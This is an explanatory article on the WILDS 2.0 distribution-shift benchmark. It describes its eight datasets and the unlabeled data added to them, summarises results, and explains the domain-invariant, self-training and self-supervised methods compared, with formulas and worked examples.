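# Unlabeled data in the WILDS 2.0 distribution-shift benchmark: what the results showed

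## Distribution shift and why unlabeled data were expected to help

WILDS is a public collection of datasets for testing machine-learning models under distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ systematically from the data it was trained on. A group centred at Stanford University first released it in December 2020, and the version it presented at a conference in July 2021 has ten labeled datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and satellite imaging. In December 2021 the group added millions of unlabeled examples to test whether existing methods could use them to make models perform better under such shifts.

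One of the ten datasets concerns breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, into some 450,000 small square images. The model has to decide whether the centre of an image contains any tumor tissue. It was trained on 302,436 images from three of the hospitals. The researchers used images from a fourth hospital to tune the training and kept those from the fifth for the final test because they looked the most distinctive. Half the images in each set show tumor, so random guessing scores 50%.

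The model correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the three training hospitals, but its accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, and their methods vary. Earlier research had identified staining as the main source of variation between hospitals in similar data. The fifth hospital's images might also have been harder to classify, so Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the shift was the main cause of the drop.

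The model came from empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard form of supervised training. An algorithm adjusts the model *f* until its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is as small as possible over the *n* labeled training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is an input, such as an image, and *y* is its correct label. The average includes only examples from the training hospitals. If a certain shade of purple is correlated with tumor at those three hospitals, ERM does not penalize the model for relying on it.

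In-distribution (ID) performance is performance on test data that resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is performance on data from the shifted setting. The gap between them is the usual measure of how much the shift hurts a model, but it can mislead if one test set is harder than the other. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of wheat photographs, in which a model has to find each head of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so a model could score worse in a new region even after training there. Where they had enough data, they therefore used the same test set for both measurements, and measured ID performance with a model that had also trained on some data from the shifted setting. Elsewhere they measured ID performance on held-out data from the training distribution.

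### New domains and neglected subpopulations

WILDS divides its data into domains, groups of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera. Each domain *d* has its own distribution $P_d$ of inputs and labels, and the training data are a mixture of domains with certain weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

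In this scheme, a distribution shift is a change in the weights *q*. The tumor case is extreme because the test hospital has zero weight in training. Koh and colleagues call this problem domain generalization. It also arises in wildlife monitoring, when ecologists train a species classifier on photographs from some automatic cameras and then want to use it on new cameras, where the light, vegetation and mix of animals differ. In such problems, the score is usually the average over the test data.

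In a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but some are rare there. In one WILDS dataset, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not. It can do well on average and still wrongly flag harmless comments because they mention Black or LGBTQ people. ERM can leave these errors uncorrected because a small group contributes little to the average loss. WILDS therefore scores the model on the demographic group where it does worst.

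Some datasets combine both kinds of shift. In one set of satellite images, the model learns to recognise land use from pictures taken before 2013 and is tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. Its score is its accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Koh and colleagues found that the differences between regions appeared only when the years changed as well.

### What the first version of WILDS found

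On all ten datasets, ERM did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution. Koh and colleagues then tried three training methods that use domain labels, which identify, for example, the hospital or camera each training example came from. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. IRM penalizes features for which the best classifier differs between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain with the highest current loss. The table gives the results for five of the datasets.

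| Task and shift | Metric (%) | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CORAL, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor tissue, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal species, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
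| Code completion, new repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

(Macro F1 combines missed and false detections into one score per species and averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. For the comments, the ID figure is the average over all comments.)

The three methods clearly helped only on the comments dataset. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 14 points, but that accuracy was still far below the 92.2% average. Koh and colleagues attribute CORAL's and IRM's gains on the dataset to a side effect of their implementation, which sampled the minority groups more often. On the other nine datasets, the only result above ERM's was CORAL's on the animal photographs, which was 1.8 points higher. ERM's results on those photographs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across repeated runs. On the tumor task, the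 researchers tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties and ended up choosing the weakest available setting for both.

These gaps do not show how often shifts cause trouble in practice, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped a lot and left out others, including several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, where the drop was modest. The comparison does show that the available remedies mostly failed on real shifts known to be harmful. In a 2021 blog post presenting the benchmark, the Stanford AI Lab saw substantial room for better algorithms and model architectures.

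### The appeal of unlabeled data

Koh and colleagues partly excused the methods because most had been designed for other settings. CORAL, for example, was built for unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the learner has labeled examples from a source distribution and unlabeled examples from the target distribution, where the model will be used. WILDS 1.0 had no unlabeled data, so CORAL could only make the network represent data from the three training hospitals similarly, with no data from the test hospital.

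Unlabeled data were also plentiful. The tumor images came from a collection of 1,000 slides, only 50 of which have tumor annotations, because a pathologist has to mark the tumor regions by hand. Koh and colleagues had already suggested that the other 950 might be useful. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) made the case more generally in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. Hospitals accumulate slides in their normal work, and satellites photograph the whole planet, but labels for a task such as estimating household wealth from satellite images require surveyors in the field.

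More importantly, unlabeled data can come from the target itself. A hospital that wants to use the tumor classifier may have no annotated slides, but its unannotated slides still show its own staining. In the tumor experiment, models that differed only in their random starting point did about equally well at the tuning hospital, but their results at the fifth hospital varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. The researchers could not reliably tell from the training or tuning data which models to trust. Unlabeled images from the fifth hospital would at least add information about the place where the models' performance differed.

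Unlabeled examples show how the inputs have changed, but not how inputs relate to labels in the new setting. A method has to make an assumption about that relationship, for instance that a change in how tissue is stained doesn't alter a tumor's shape.

### Successes on sketches, renderings and digits

By 2021 there was a good deal of evidence that such assumptions could help. Much of the earlier work adapted models from computer-generated images to photographs, since computers can produce labeled renderings at little cost. In *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Bousmalis and colleagues adapted a classifier from synthetic to real pictures of objects. When also trained on 1,000 labeled real images, it did much better than a classifier trained on those 1,000 images and the synthetic ones without adaptation.

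The largest gains came from methods first developed for semi-supervised learning, where labels are scarce but labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised Models are Strong Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Learners*, argued that semi-supervised learning and adaptation to a new distribution are closely related in their objectives and solutions. Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *AdaMatch*, adapted one such method to distribution shift and tested it on two standard collections. One has five sets of digit images, including handwritten digits and house numbers. The other, DomainNet, covers 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. For every possible pair of sets within a collection, the researchers trained on one with labels and the other without, then measured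 accuracy on the second.

On the digits, AdaMatch raised average accuracy from the baseline's 62.5% to 97.8%, against 98.8% for a model that had all the target labels. On DomainNet it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 28.7%, against 65.9% with all the labels. AdaMatch therefore closed nearly all of the gap on digits and about a fifth of it on DomainNet. The baseline was not quite plain ERM, because it trained on labeled source data but also used the unlabeled images to update the statistics the network uses to rescale its internal signals.

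Two results from the same experiments were less encouraging. Maximum classifier discrepancy, an established method for aligning source and target features, scored below the baseline on both collections when the networks were trained from scratch. AdaMatch was also sensitive to when training stopped. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, it peaked at 35.6% on DomainNet but fell to 28.2% by the end of the normal schedule. Identifying that peak would have required labels for the target data.

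Results with a few target labels were consistent with the main findings. *Surprisingly Simple Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Pretraining and Consistency* reports that its method, which does not explicitly align source and target, outperformed recent methods on DomainNet and on VisDA-17, a test of adaptation from renderings to photographs.

### Why this might not carry over

Sagawa and colleagues doubted that these results would hold for the shifts that occur in deployment. The standard tests mostly changed the style of a picture, from photograph to sketch or from one set of digits to another, and robustness to one kind of shift need not extend to another. Koh and colleagues had cited evidence that models robust to artificially corrupted images can still fail when the dataset changes, and that a technique that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it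 on satellite images.

There were also more specific reasons for caution. AdaMatch adjusts its predicted labels for the unlabeled images towards the mix of classes in the source data, since the mix in the target is normally unknown. Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation gets worse the further apart the two mixes are. This is a concern for wildlife cameras, because one camera may photograph mostly deer and the next mostly birds. In text, earlier studies had moved models from one kind of writing to another, such as from news to social media, whereas WILDS measures how well a model performs for particular demographic groups or for the reviewers it serves worst. The standard image tests focused on recognising objects, so they gave little evidence about predicting a number from a satellite image or the activity of a molecule.

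Some evidence from real applications was favourable. Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlabeled satellite images improved OOD accuracy in predicting land cover and cropland. But no one had tested many methods across many such problems under the same rules.

The WILDS 2.0 experiments covered methods from three families. Domain-invariant training penalizes differences between the network's internal features for labeled and unlabeled examples, so that a classifier trained on the labeled ones may also work on the unlabeled ones. Self-training has a model label the unlabeled examples and then trains on those guesses as if they were correct. Self-supervised pretraining trains the network on a made-up task with the unlabeled data, such as filling in hidden words, before it learns the real task from labels.

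In December 2021, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which added 14.5 million unlabeled examples across eight of the ten datasets and left the labeled data and metrics unchanged. Most of the methods they tested did not beat ERM. The only clear gains were on two image-classification datasets, one of tumor images and one of satellite images of land use.

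## The unlabeled data added to eight datasets

### Four types of domain

WILDS 1.0 gave each labeled domain one of three roles. Source domains supply labeled examples for training, validation domains supply them for tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate and deciding when to stop training), and target domains supply them for the final test. Sagawa and colleagues kept these roles in WILDS 2.0 and added a fourth type, extra domains, which have no labeled examples. The table shows how a method may use data from each type.

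| Type of domain | Labeled examples | Unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training | Training, where available |
| Validation | Tuning | Training, where available |
| Target | Final test only | Training, where available |
| Extra | None | Training, where available |

The labeled and unlabeled examples are separate, so a method may train on unlabeled images from the test hospital but not on the test images themselves.

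In most of the datasets, the four types do not overlap. The online comments are an exception, because the model trains on comments about the same demographic groups that appear in the test. Because the labeled data did not change, Sagawa and colleagues ask researchers to report all results on one common benchmark and note which unlabeled data, if any, a method used.

### The two datasets without unlabeled data

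Sagawa and colleagues added no unlabeled data to Py150 or RxRx1. In Py150, a model predicts the next piece of a computer program. Any program already contains the answer, so unlabeled data for this task do not exist. In RxRx1, a model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. The researchers note that unlabeled data are not typically available for this task, presumably because a laboratory knows which treatment it gave the cells.

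A similar objection applies to the Amazon dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues did extend. Its labels are the reviews' star ratings, which they acknowledge are always available in practice. They included the reviews because research on sentiment classification, the task of judging whether a text is favourable, often uses unlabeled text. Amazon therefore stands in for other sentiment problems in which ratings are missing.

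### The eight datasets and their sizes

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Photograph from an automatic camera | One of 182 animal classes | Camera | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Small image of lymph-node tissue | Tumor or normal | Hospital | Average accuracy |
| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 building or land-use types | Year and world region | Accuracy in the worst region |
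| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of household wealth | Country, urban or rural | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
| GlobalWheat | Photograph of a wheat field from above | Box around each wheat head | Photography session | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Structure of a molecule | Results of 128 biological tests | Scaffold (structural group) | Average precision, averaged over tests |
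| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group |
| Amazon | Product review | One to five stars | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

For Amazon, accuracy is calculated separately for each reviewer, and the score is the 10th percentile, so predictions are at least that accurate for about nine reviewers in ten. The PovertyMap score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Koh and colleagues use the lower of the urban and rural correlations because earlier work had found wealth especially hard to predict within each group.

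In GlobalWheat a predicted box matches a true one if the two overlap enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

A box counts as correct if this ratio exceeds a fixed value. For the molecules, average precision measures how well a model ranks those that test positive above those that test negative. It suits data in which one of the two outcomes is rare.

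The next table gives the number of examples. The last column shows which type of unlabeled data Sagawa and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Dataset | Labeled, all splits | Unlabeled, source | Unlabeled, validation | Unlabeled, target | Unlabeled, extra | Type used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 203,029 | – | – | – | 819,120 | Extra |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | 1,799,247 | 600,030 | 600,030 | – | Target |
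| FMoW | 141,696 | 11,948 | 155,313 | 173,208 | – | Target |
| PovertyMap | 19,669 | 181,948 | 24,173 | 55,275 | – | Target |
| GlobalWheat | 6,515 | 5,997 | 2,000 | 8,997 | 42,445 | Target |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 437,929 | 4,052,627 | 430,325 | 517,048 | – | Target |
| CivilComments | 448,000 | – | – | – | 1,551,515 | Extra |
| Amazon | 539,502 | – | 266,066 | 268,761 | 2,927,841 | Target |

(PovertyMap has five different divisions of its countries into source, validation and target. The unlabeled counts are for the first of them.)

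The five million molecules make up more than a third of the 14.5 million unlabeled examples, but they are a download of only 1.2 GB. The 59,439 wheat photographs take up 103 GB. These sizes come from the project's README file, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

To keep the experiments simple, Sagawa and colleagues used only one type of unlabeled data per dataset. They chose target data where they had them, so that a method could adapt directly to the test setting. iWildCam and CivilComments have no unlabeled target data, so they used the extra domains for those two. The sets they used total about 4 million examples, a little over a quarter of what they released. The share was 15% for GlobalWheat and 8% for Amazon. The main comparison therefore does not show what the methods could do with all the unlabeled data at once.

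### Class proportions in the tumor and wildlife images

The labeled part of Camelyon17 comes from ten annotated slides per hospital. For the unlabeled part, Sagawa and colleagues took 90 other slides from each of the same five hospitals and cut 6,667 small images at random from each slide.

Half the labeled images contain tumor. The unlabeled images were chosen at random, so Sagawa and colleagues expect them to have a mix similar to that of a whole slide, where about 95% of images are normal tissue. By that estimate, about 30,000 of the 600,030 unlabeled images from the test hospital contain tumor.

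The random sample is closer to what a hospital would have in its archive. But the test images are also half tumor, so the unlabeled images have a different class mix from the test images even when both come from the test hospital. This mismatch is a particular problem for domain-invariant training, which tries to make labeled and unlabeled images look alike to the classifier.

iWildCam has a problem of a different kind. Its labeled photographs come from 323 cameras and its unlabeled ones from 3,215 others, all from the Wildlife Conservation Society. The researchers wanted the unlabeled photographs to represent a newly installed network of cameras. A single camera can take 10,000 pictures in a month, and identifying the animals takes expertise, so unlabeled photographs pile up quickly in practice.

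Of the 819,120 unlabeled photographs, 108,452 (13%) show species that do not appear in the labeled training and test sets. A model trained only on the labeled photographs cannot have learned these species, so self-training will give it wrong labels for nearly all of these pictures. Sagawa and colleagues describe the labeled and unlabeled cameras as very similar apart from the dates of some photographs, but this figure suggests that the two groups of cameras photographed noticeably different animals.

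The unlabeled photographs do not come from the 48 test cameras either. A model might learn from them to handle a wider range of backgrounds and lighting, but they contain no information about the test locations. The methods therefore faced a harder problem on iWildCam than on the six datasets with unlabeled target data.

### Shared places and shared articles

FMoW tests a model on satellite images from later years than those it trained on. Sagawa and colleagues built the unlabeled set from images in the original FMoW collection that WILDS 1.0 had left out. Some come from a withheld part of that collection and show places that do not appear in the labeled data. Others, from the validation and target years, show places that appear in the labeled training set.

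An unlabeled image from 2016 may thus be a later picture of a site in the labeled training set. None of the unlabeled images shows a place from the labeled validation or test sets, so the test still measures performance on new places. But a later picture of a familiar site should often be easier to label correctly than a picture of an unknown one, which might make self-training easier on FMoW than it would be with only new sites. The experiments used images of familiar and new sites together, so their results don't show how much the familiar sites contributed. Including familiar sites is realistic for someone who monitors the same places year after year.

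For CivilComments, Sagawa and colleagues added back many comments that Koh and colleagues had excluded because nobody had annotated them for demographic identities. These unlabeled comments come from the same source as the labeled ones. At least ten crowdworkers had judged each labeled comment for toxicity and for whether it mentioned any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Models are scored on 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a toxic or non-toxic label.

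The researchers placed these comments in a single extra domain only because they could not sort them into the 16 groups. The comments may mention any number of identities. About 92% come from the same articles as labeled comments, including 140,082 from the same articles as test comments, even though WILDS keeps the articles in its labeled training and test sets separate. The researchers treat the labeled and unlabeled comments as samples from one distribution, so they did not run domain-invariant training on this dataset.

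The unlabeled comments therefore add more data, but not from a new setting. They also do not indicate which comments belong to the groups where the model does badly. Sagawa and colleagues call it an open question whether such data can help with bias.

### How closely the target data match the test

In four of the six datasets with unlabeled target data, how closely those data match the test data depends on details that the counts don't include.

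Koh and colleagues used scaffolds, clusters of molecules with a similar structure, as the domains of OGB-MolPCBA. The largest scaffolds are in the training set and the smallest are in the test set. Each of the 43,793 labeled molecules in the test set has a different scaffold. For the unlabeled data, Sagawa and colleagues drew five million molecules at random from PubChem, a large public database of chemicals that was also the source of the labeled molecules.

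They then had to decide which scaffold group each new molecule belonged to. They computed a fingerprint for every molecule, a list of 1,024 numbers that describes its structure. They compared each unlabeled molecule *a* with every labeled molecule *b* by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that the two share divided by the number that at least one of them has:

$$J(a, b) = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a \cup F_b|}$$

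Here $F_a$ is the set of features in the fingerprint of *a*. Each unlabeled molecule went into the scaffold group of the labeled molecule most similar to it, so a "target" molecule in the unlabeled set is one whose most similar labeled molecule is in the test set. The two may be only loosely similar, because the procedure assigns every molecule to a group however low its highest similarity is.

The labeled and unlabeled molecules may also differ in ways that nobody has documented. Laboratories have tested only a small portion of the molecules in PubChem, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that the choice may not have been random. Laboratories could, for example, have favored molecules that were easy to obtain.

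In GlobalWheat, a domain is one photography session, with a given place, time and camera. The 18 source sessions took place in Europe, the eight validation sessions in Japan, China and Sudan, and the 21 target sessions in Australia and North America. Research institutes collect far more field photographs than they can label, because drawing boxes around crowded, overlapping wheat heads is slow.

The unlabeled target photographs come from only nine of the test sessions, three in Mexico and six in the United States, according to the session list in the paper by Sagawa and colleagues. The 11 Australian test sessions and the Canadian one have none. Since the score is an average over sessions, more than half of it depends on sessions from which the methods had no unlabeled data. The experiments did not use the extra domains, which include two more sessions from Canada and none from Australia.

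PovertyMap covers 23 African countries, and its labels come from household surveys. Sagawa and colleagues added 261,396 unlabeled images from the same satellite as the labeled ones, showing places roughly near the survey locations. The dataset divides the countries in five ways, and the first division has 13 source, five validation and five target countries. Earlier studies also used unlabeled images to predict poverty, but they tested their models on new places within the training countries. Unlabeled images from the target countries allow the harder test of predicting wealth in countries that supplied no training labels.

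For Amazon, the unlabeled data includes every available review by the validation and target reviewers that was not already in the labeled data. The 1,334 target reviewers average 75 labeled and about 200 unlabeled reviews each. All the groups of reviewers come from the same distribution, so source and target differ in who the individual reviewers are and how they write and rate. The 21,694 extra reviewers wrote at least 75 reviews each and do not appear in the labeled data.

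### Unlabeled data with hidden labels

For iWildCam, FMoW, CivilComments and Amazon, Sagawa and colleagues took labeled examples from the original collections and discarded the labels. Because the true labels existed, they could count the unfamiliar species in iWildCam and run a control in which a model trained on the same examples with their labels.

The benchmark has no hidden labels for the unlabeled examples in Camelyon17, PovertyMap, GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA. It therefore offers no direct way to check how many pseudo-labels are correct on these four datasets, and the proportion of tumor in the unlabeled Camelyon17 images is an estimate. Of the two datasets on which methods clearly gained from unlabeled data, only FMoW has hidden labels.

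### Small disagreements in the published counts

The numbers above follow the appendix tables of the WILDS 2.0 paper, which differ in places from the paper's overview figure and text. For GlobalWheat, the overview figure lists 11 validation and 18 target sessions, while the appendix lists 8 and 21. The totals are the same, but the list of individual sessions agrees with the appendix.

For Camelyon17, the text gives a total of 3,000,150 unlabeled images, and the table gives 2,999,307. The first number is the total for 450 slides with 6,667 images each, but one slide had only 5,824 usable images, which accounts for the difference of 843.

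The paper also puts the growth of the datasets at 3 to 13 times, but its own counts, with labeled examples included in the new total, give a range from 3.4 times for FMoW to 14.3 times for PovertyMap. These differences are too small to affect the interpretation of the results.

The two WILDS papers have a larger discrepancy in the number of Amazon reviewers. Koh and colleagues report 5,008 in the training set, while Sagawa and colleagues list 1,252 source reviewers, although they describe the labeled data as identical. The table above uses the later paper's count of reviews.

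## The methods compared and the rules of the comparison

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with seven methods that use unlabeled data. Two use domain-invariant training (CORAL and DANN), three use self-training (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student), and two use self-supervised pretraining (SwAV and masked language modeling). On each dataset, every method trained on the same labeled examples, and those that use unlabeled data all had the same unlabeled examples. The researchers chose methods that had done well on popular adaptation tests such as DomainNet, or that had improved accuracy on ImageNet by using unlabeled images from the internet.

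### ERM and the image augmentations

Data augmentation makes random changes to a training input that should leave its label the same. For example, a slightly rotated photograph of a deer still shows a deer. For the three image-classification datasets, the researchers defined a weak and a strong version. Weak augmentation randomly flips the image left to right. Strong augmentation adds RandAugment, which applies two operations drawn at random from a fixed pool, each at a random strength, and Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image. The pool includes changes to brightness, contrast, color and sharpness, as well as rotations, shifts and shears.

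ERM with strong augmentation minimizes

$$L_{\text{labeled}} = \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L} \ell\big(f(A(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is a strongly augmented copy of the labeled input $x_i$, and $n_L$ is the number of labeled examples in a batch, the small group of examples the algorithm processes at one time. The other methods all use this loss too, either with a second loss on the unlabeled data or after pretraining.

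The color changes matter most for the tumor images because, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, they simulate differences in staining between hospitals. ERM with augmentation therefore trains on images with varied colors without any data from the test hospital. A method that uses unlabeled images is useful for this task only if it gains something from them beyond what augmentation provides.

PovertyMap needed its own augmentations because its satellite images have seven channels, not just the usual red, green and blue. The strong augmentation combines a flip, a random geometric distortion, color changes to the three visible channels and Cutout on all seven. The researchers used no augmentation on the other four datasets. On CivilComments, where toxic comments are a minority, they put equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in each labeled batch.

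### Domain-invariant training: CORAL and DANN

A neural network can be thought of as two parts. A featurizer $\phi$ turns the input into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier $g$ turns the features into a prediction, so $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$. Domain-invariant training adds its penalty on the features to the labeled loss:

$$L = L_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. The motivation is theoretical work that relates the gap between ID and OOD performance to a measure of how far apart the source and target distributions are.

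At each step, CORAL (correlation alignment) computes the features of a labeled and an unlabeled batch, both strongly augmented. It then takes the mean of every feature in each batch, and the covariances, which measure how each pair of features varies together. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \lVert \mu_L - \mu_U \rVert^2 + \lVert C_L - C_U \rVert_F^2$$

where $\mu$ is the list of means, $C$ is the table of covariances, and the subscripts stand for labeled and unlabeled. Each term squares the differences entry by entry and adds them up. If one feature measured how purple an image is, and averaged 0.9 on the labeled images and 0.4 on the unlabeled ones, it would add 0.25 to the first term. Training can reduce the penalty by making the featurizer respond less to that shade of purple.

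DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) uses a second network, the discriminator $D$, to measure the difference. The discriminator receives the features of an example and predicts whether the example came from the labeled or the unlabeled batch. Its loss is

$$L_D = \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L} \ell\big(D(\phi(A(x_i))),\, 1\big) + \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{j=1}^{n_U} \ell\big(D(\phi(A(u_j))),\, 0\big)$$

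where $u_j$ is an unlabeled input and $n_U$ is the number of them in the batch. Training updates the discriminator to make $L_D$ smaller. At the same time it updates the featurizer and the classifier to minimize $L_{\text{labeled}} - \lambda L_D$, which rewards features that make the discriminator's loss larger. A perfect discriminator has a loss of 0, and one that always answers 50% has a loss of about 1.39 (twice the natural logarithm of 2). If the training works, the features hold little information about which batch an example came from, so the classifier cannot depend on that information either.

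Both implementations differ slightly from the original methods. The original CORAL penalized only the covariances, and neither method required augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues added strong augmentation to make the comparison with the other methods fairer.

### Self-training: Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student

All three self-training methods label an unlabeled example with the class to which the model gives the highest probability, and discard the probabilities of the other classes. That highest probability is the model's confidence. The total loss has a labeled and an unlabeled part:

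$$L = L_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{unlabeled}}$$

The methods differ in which examples they keep, which copy of the image provides the label, and how often the labels change.

Pseudo-Label makes new labels in every batch. It applies strong augmentation to the unlabeled image, takes the predicted class $\tilde{y}_j$ as the label and computes the loss on the same augmented copy, but only if the confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$:

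$$L_{\text{unlabeled}} = \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{j=1}^{n_U} \mathbf{1}\big\{\max_c p(c \mid A(u_j)) \ge \tau\big\}\; \ell\big(f(A(u_j)),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The update on the unlabeled loss makes the model more confident in its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Since most labels are wrong while the model is still inaccurate, the weight $\lambda$ on this loss starts at zero and rises linearly over the first 40% of training.

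FixMatch also makes new labels in every batch, but it uses two copies of each image. The label comes from a weakly augmented copy, and the model then has to predict that label from a strongly augmented one:

$$L_{\text{unlabeled}} = \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{j=1}^{n_U} \mathbf{1}\big\{\max_c p(c \mid a(u_j)) \ge \tau\big\}\; \ell\big(f(A(u_j)),\, \tilde{y}_j\big), \qquad \tilde{y}_j = \arg\max_c\, p(c \mid a(u_j))$$

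Here $a(u_j)$ is the weakly augmented copy. This is consistency regularization, which trains the model to give the same answer for an image and a distorted version of it. The weight $\lambda$ stays constant, but the unlabeled loss starts small and grows because few predictions reach the threshold early in training.

The original FixMatch applies only weak augmentation to the labeled images. Sagawa and colleagues applied strong augmentation to them, which had improved FixMatch in their tests on DomainNet and matched the augmentation they used for the other methods.

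Noisy Student changes its labels much more slowly. It works as follows:

1. Train a model, the teacher, to convergence on the labeled data.
2. Have the teacher label every unlabeled example from a weakly augmented copy, and fix those labels.
3. Train another model, the student, to convergence on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples together, with strong augmentation and dropout.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat steps 2 and 3.

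Dropout switches off part of the network at random during training. In this study it affected half the features just before the student's last layer. The student's loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L} \ell\big(f_{\text{drop}}(A(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{j=1}^{n_U} \ell\big(f_{\text{drop}}(A(u_j)),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

The method uses no confidence threshold and weights the labeled and unlabeled losses equally. The researchers ran two rounds, using their ERM models with augmentation as the first teachers. They left out an additional source of noise used in the original method, the random skipping of whole layers in the student.

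### One uncertain image under the three self-training methods

Suppose a model gives an unlabeled tissue image a 62% probability of tumor and a 38% probability of normal tissue, and the threshold is 0.8.

Pseudo-Label sets the loss for this image to zero, so the image has no effect on that update. FixMatch does the same if the 62% comes from the weakly augmented copy. The image can still affect later updates, because both methods make a new prediction each time it appears in a batch. Noisy Student labels the image as tumor and trains the student on it. If the student also gives tumor a probability of 62%, the loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or about 0.48. The label stays the same until the student has finished training.

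The next table also includes a case where the weakly augmented copy is easier to classify than the strongly augmented one. In Noisy Student, the teacher receives the weakly augmented copy and the student receives the strongly augmented one.

| Probability of tumor | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% on both copies | No loss | No loss | Label "tumor", loss 0.48 |
| 90% on the weak copy, 62% on the strong copy | No loss | Label "tumor", loss 0.48 | Label "tumor", loss 0.48 |

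In the second case, FixMatch trains the model to recognize in the distorted copy what it already recognizes in the nearly unaltered copy. Pseudo-Label discards the image because it never uses the nearly unaltered copy.

The benefit of training on an image with an uncertain label depends on how often such labels are right. If a teacher's confidence matched its accuracy, 38% of the images it labeled at 62% confidence would have the wrong label. Noisy Student includes those errors in training so that it can use all the unlabeled data. Sagawa and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95 for Pseudo-Label and FixMatch, so neither method could have used a prediction at 62% in any of their runs.

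The paper's printed algorithm for FixMatch checks the confidence on the strong copy, even though the label comes from the weak one. Read literally, it would also discard the image in the second case. The printed formula is probably a mistake, because the original method checks the weak copy and the researchers report that they tried to match that method in everything except the augmentation of labeled images.

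### Self-supervised pretraining: SwAV and masked language modeling

For the pretraining methods, the researchers started from the same initial network as for ERM and continued training it on the unlabeled data with a made-up task. They then attached a new classifier and trained the whole network on the labeled data, as in ERM.

SwAV is the method for images. It makes several randomly cropped, recolored and blurred copies of each image and has the network assign each copy to one of a set of clusters. The network must then predict the cluster of one copy from another copy of the same image. For two copies $s$ and $t$ the loss is

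$$L = -\sum_k q_s^{(k)} \log p_t^{(k)} - \sum_k q_t^{(k)} \log p_s^{(k)}$$

where $q_s^{(k)}$ is the degree to which the algorithm assigns copy $s$ to cluster $k$, and $p_t^{(k)}$ is the probability of cluster $k$ that the network predicts from copy $t$. To do well, the network has to pick up what the copies have in common, such as the shape of the cells, and disregard differences in color and position. No human label enters at this stage.

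The number of clusters was about ten times the number of classes, or about 20 for the tumor images and 620 for the land-use images. For PovertyMap, which has no classes, the researchers used 1,000 clusters because training was more stable than with 10 or 100. They also changed a setting to prevent collapse, in which a network produces the same features for every image. Pretraining ran for at most 400 passes over the data and stopped early if the loss had not fallen by more than 0.3% for five passes in a row.

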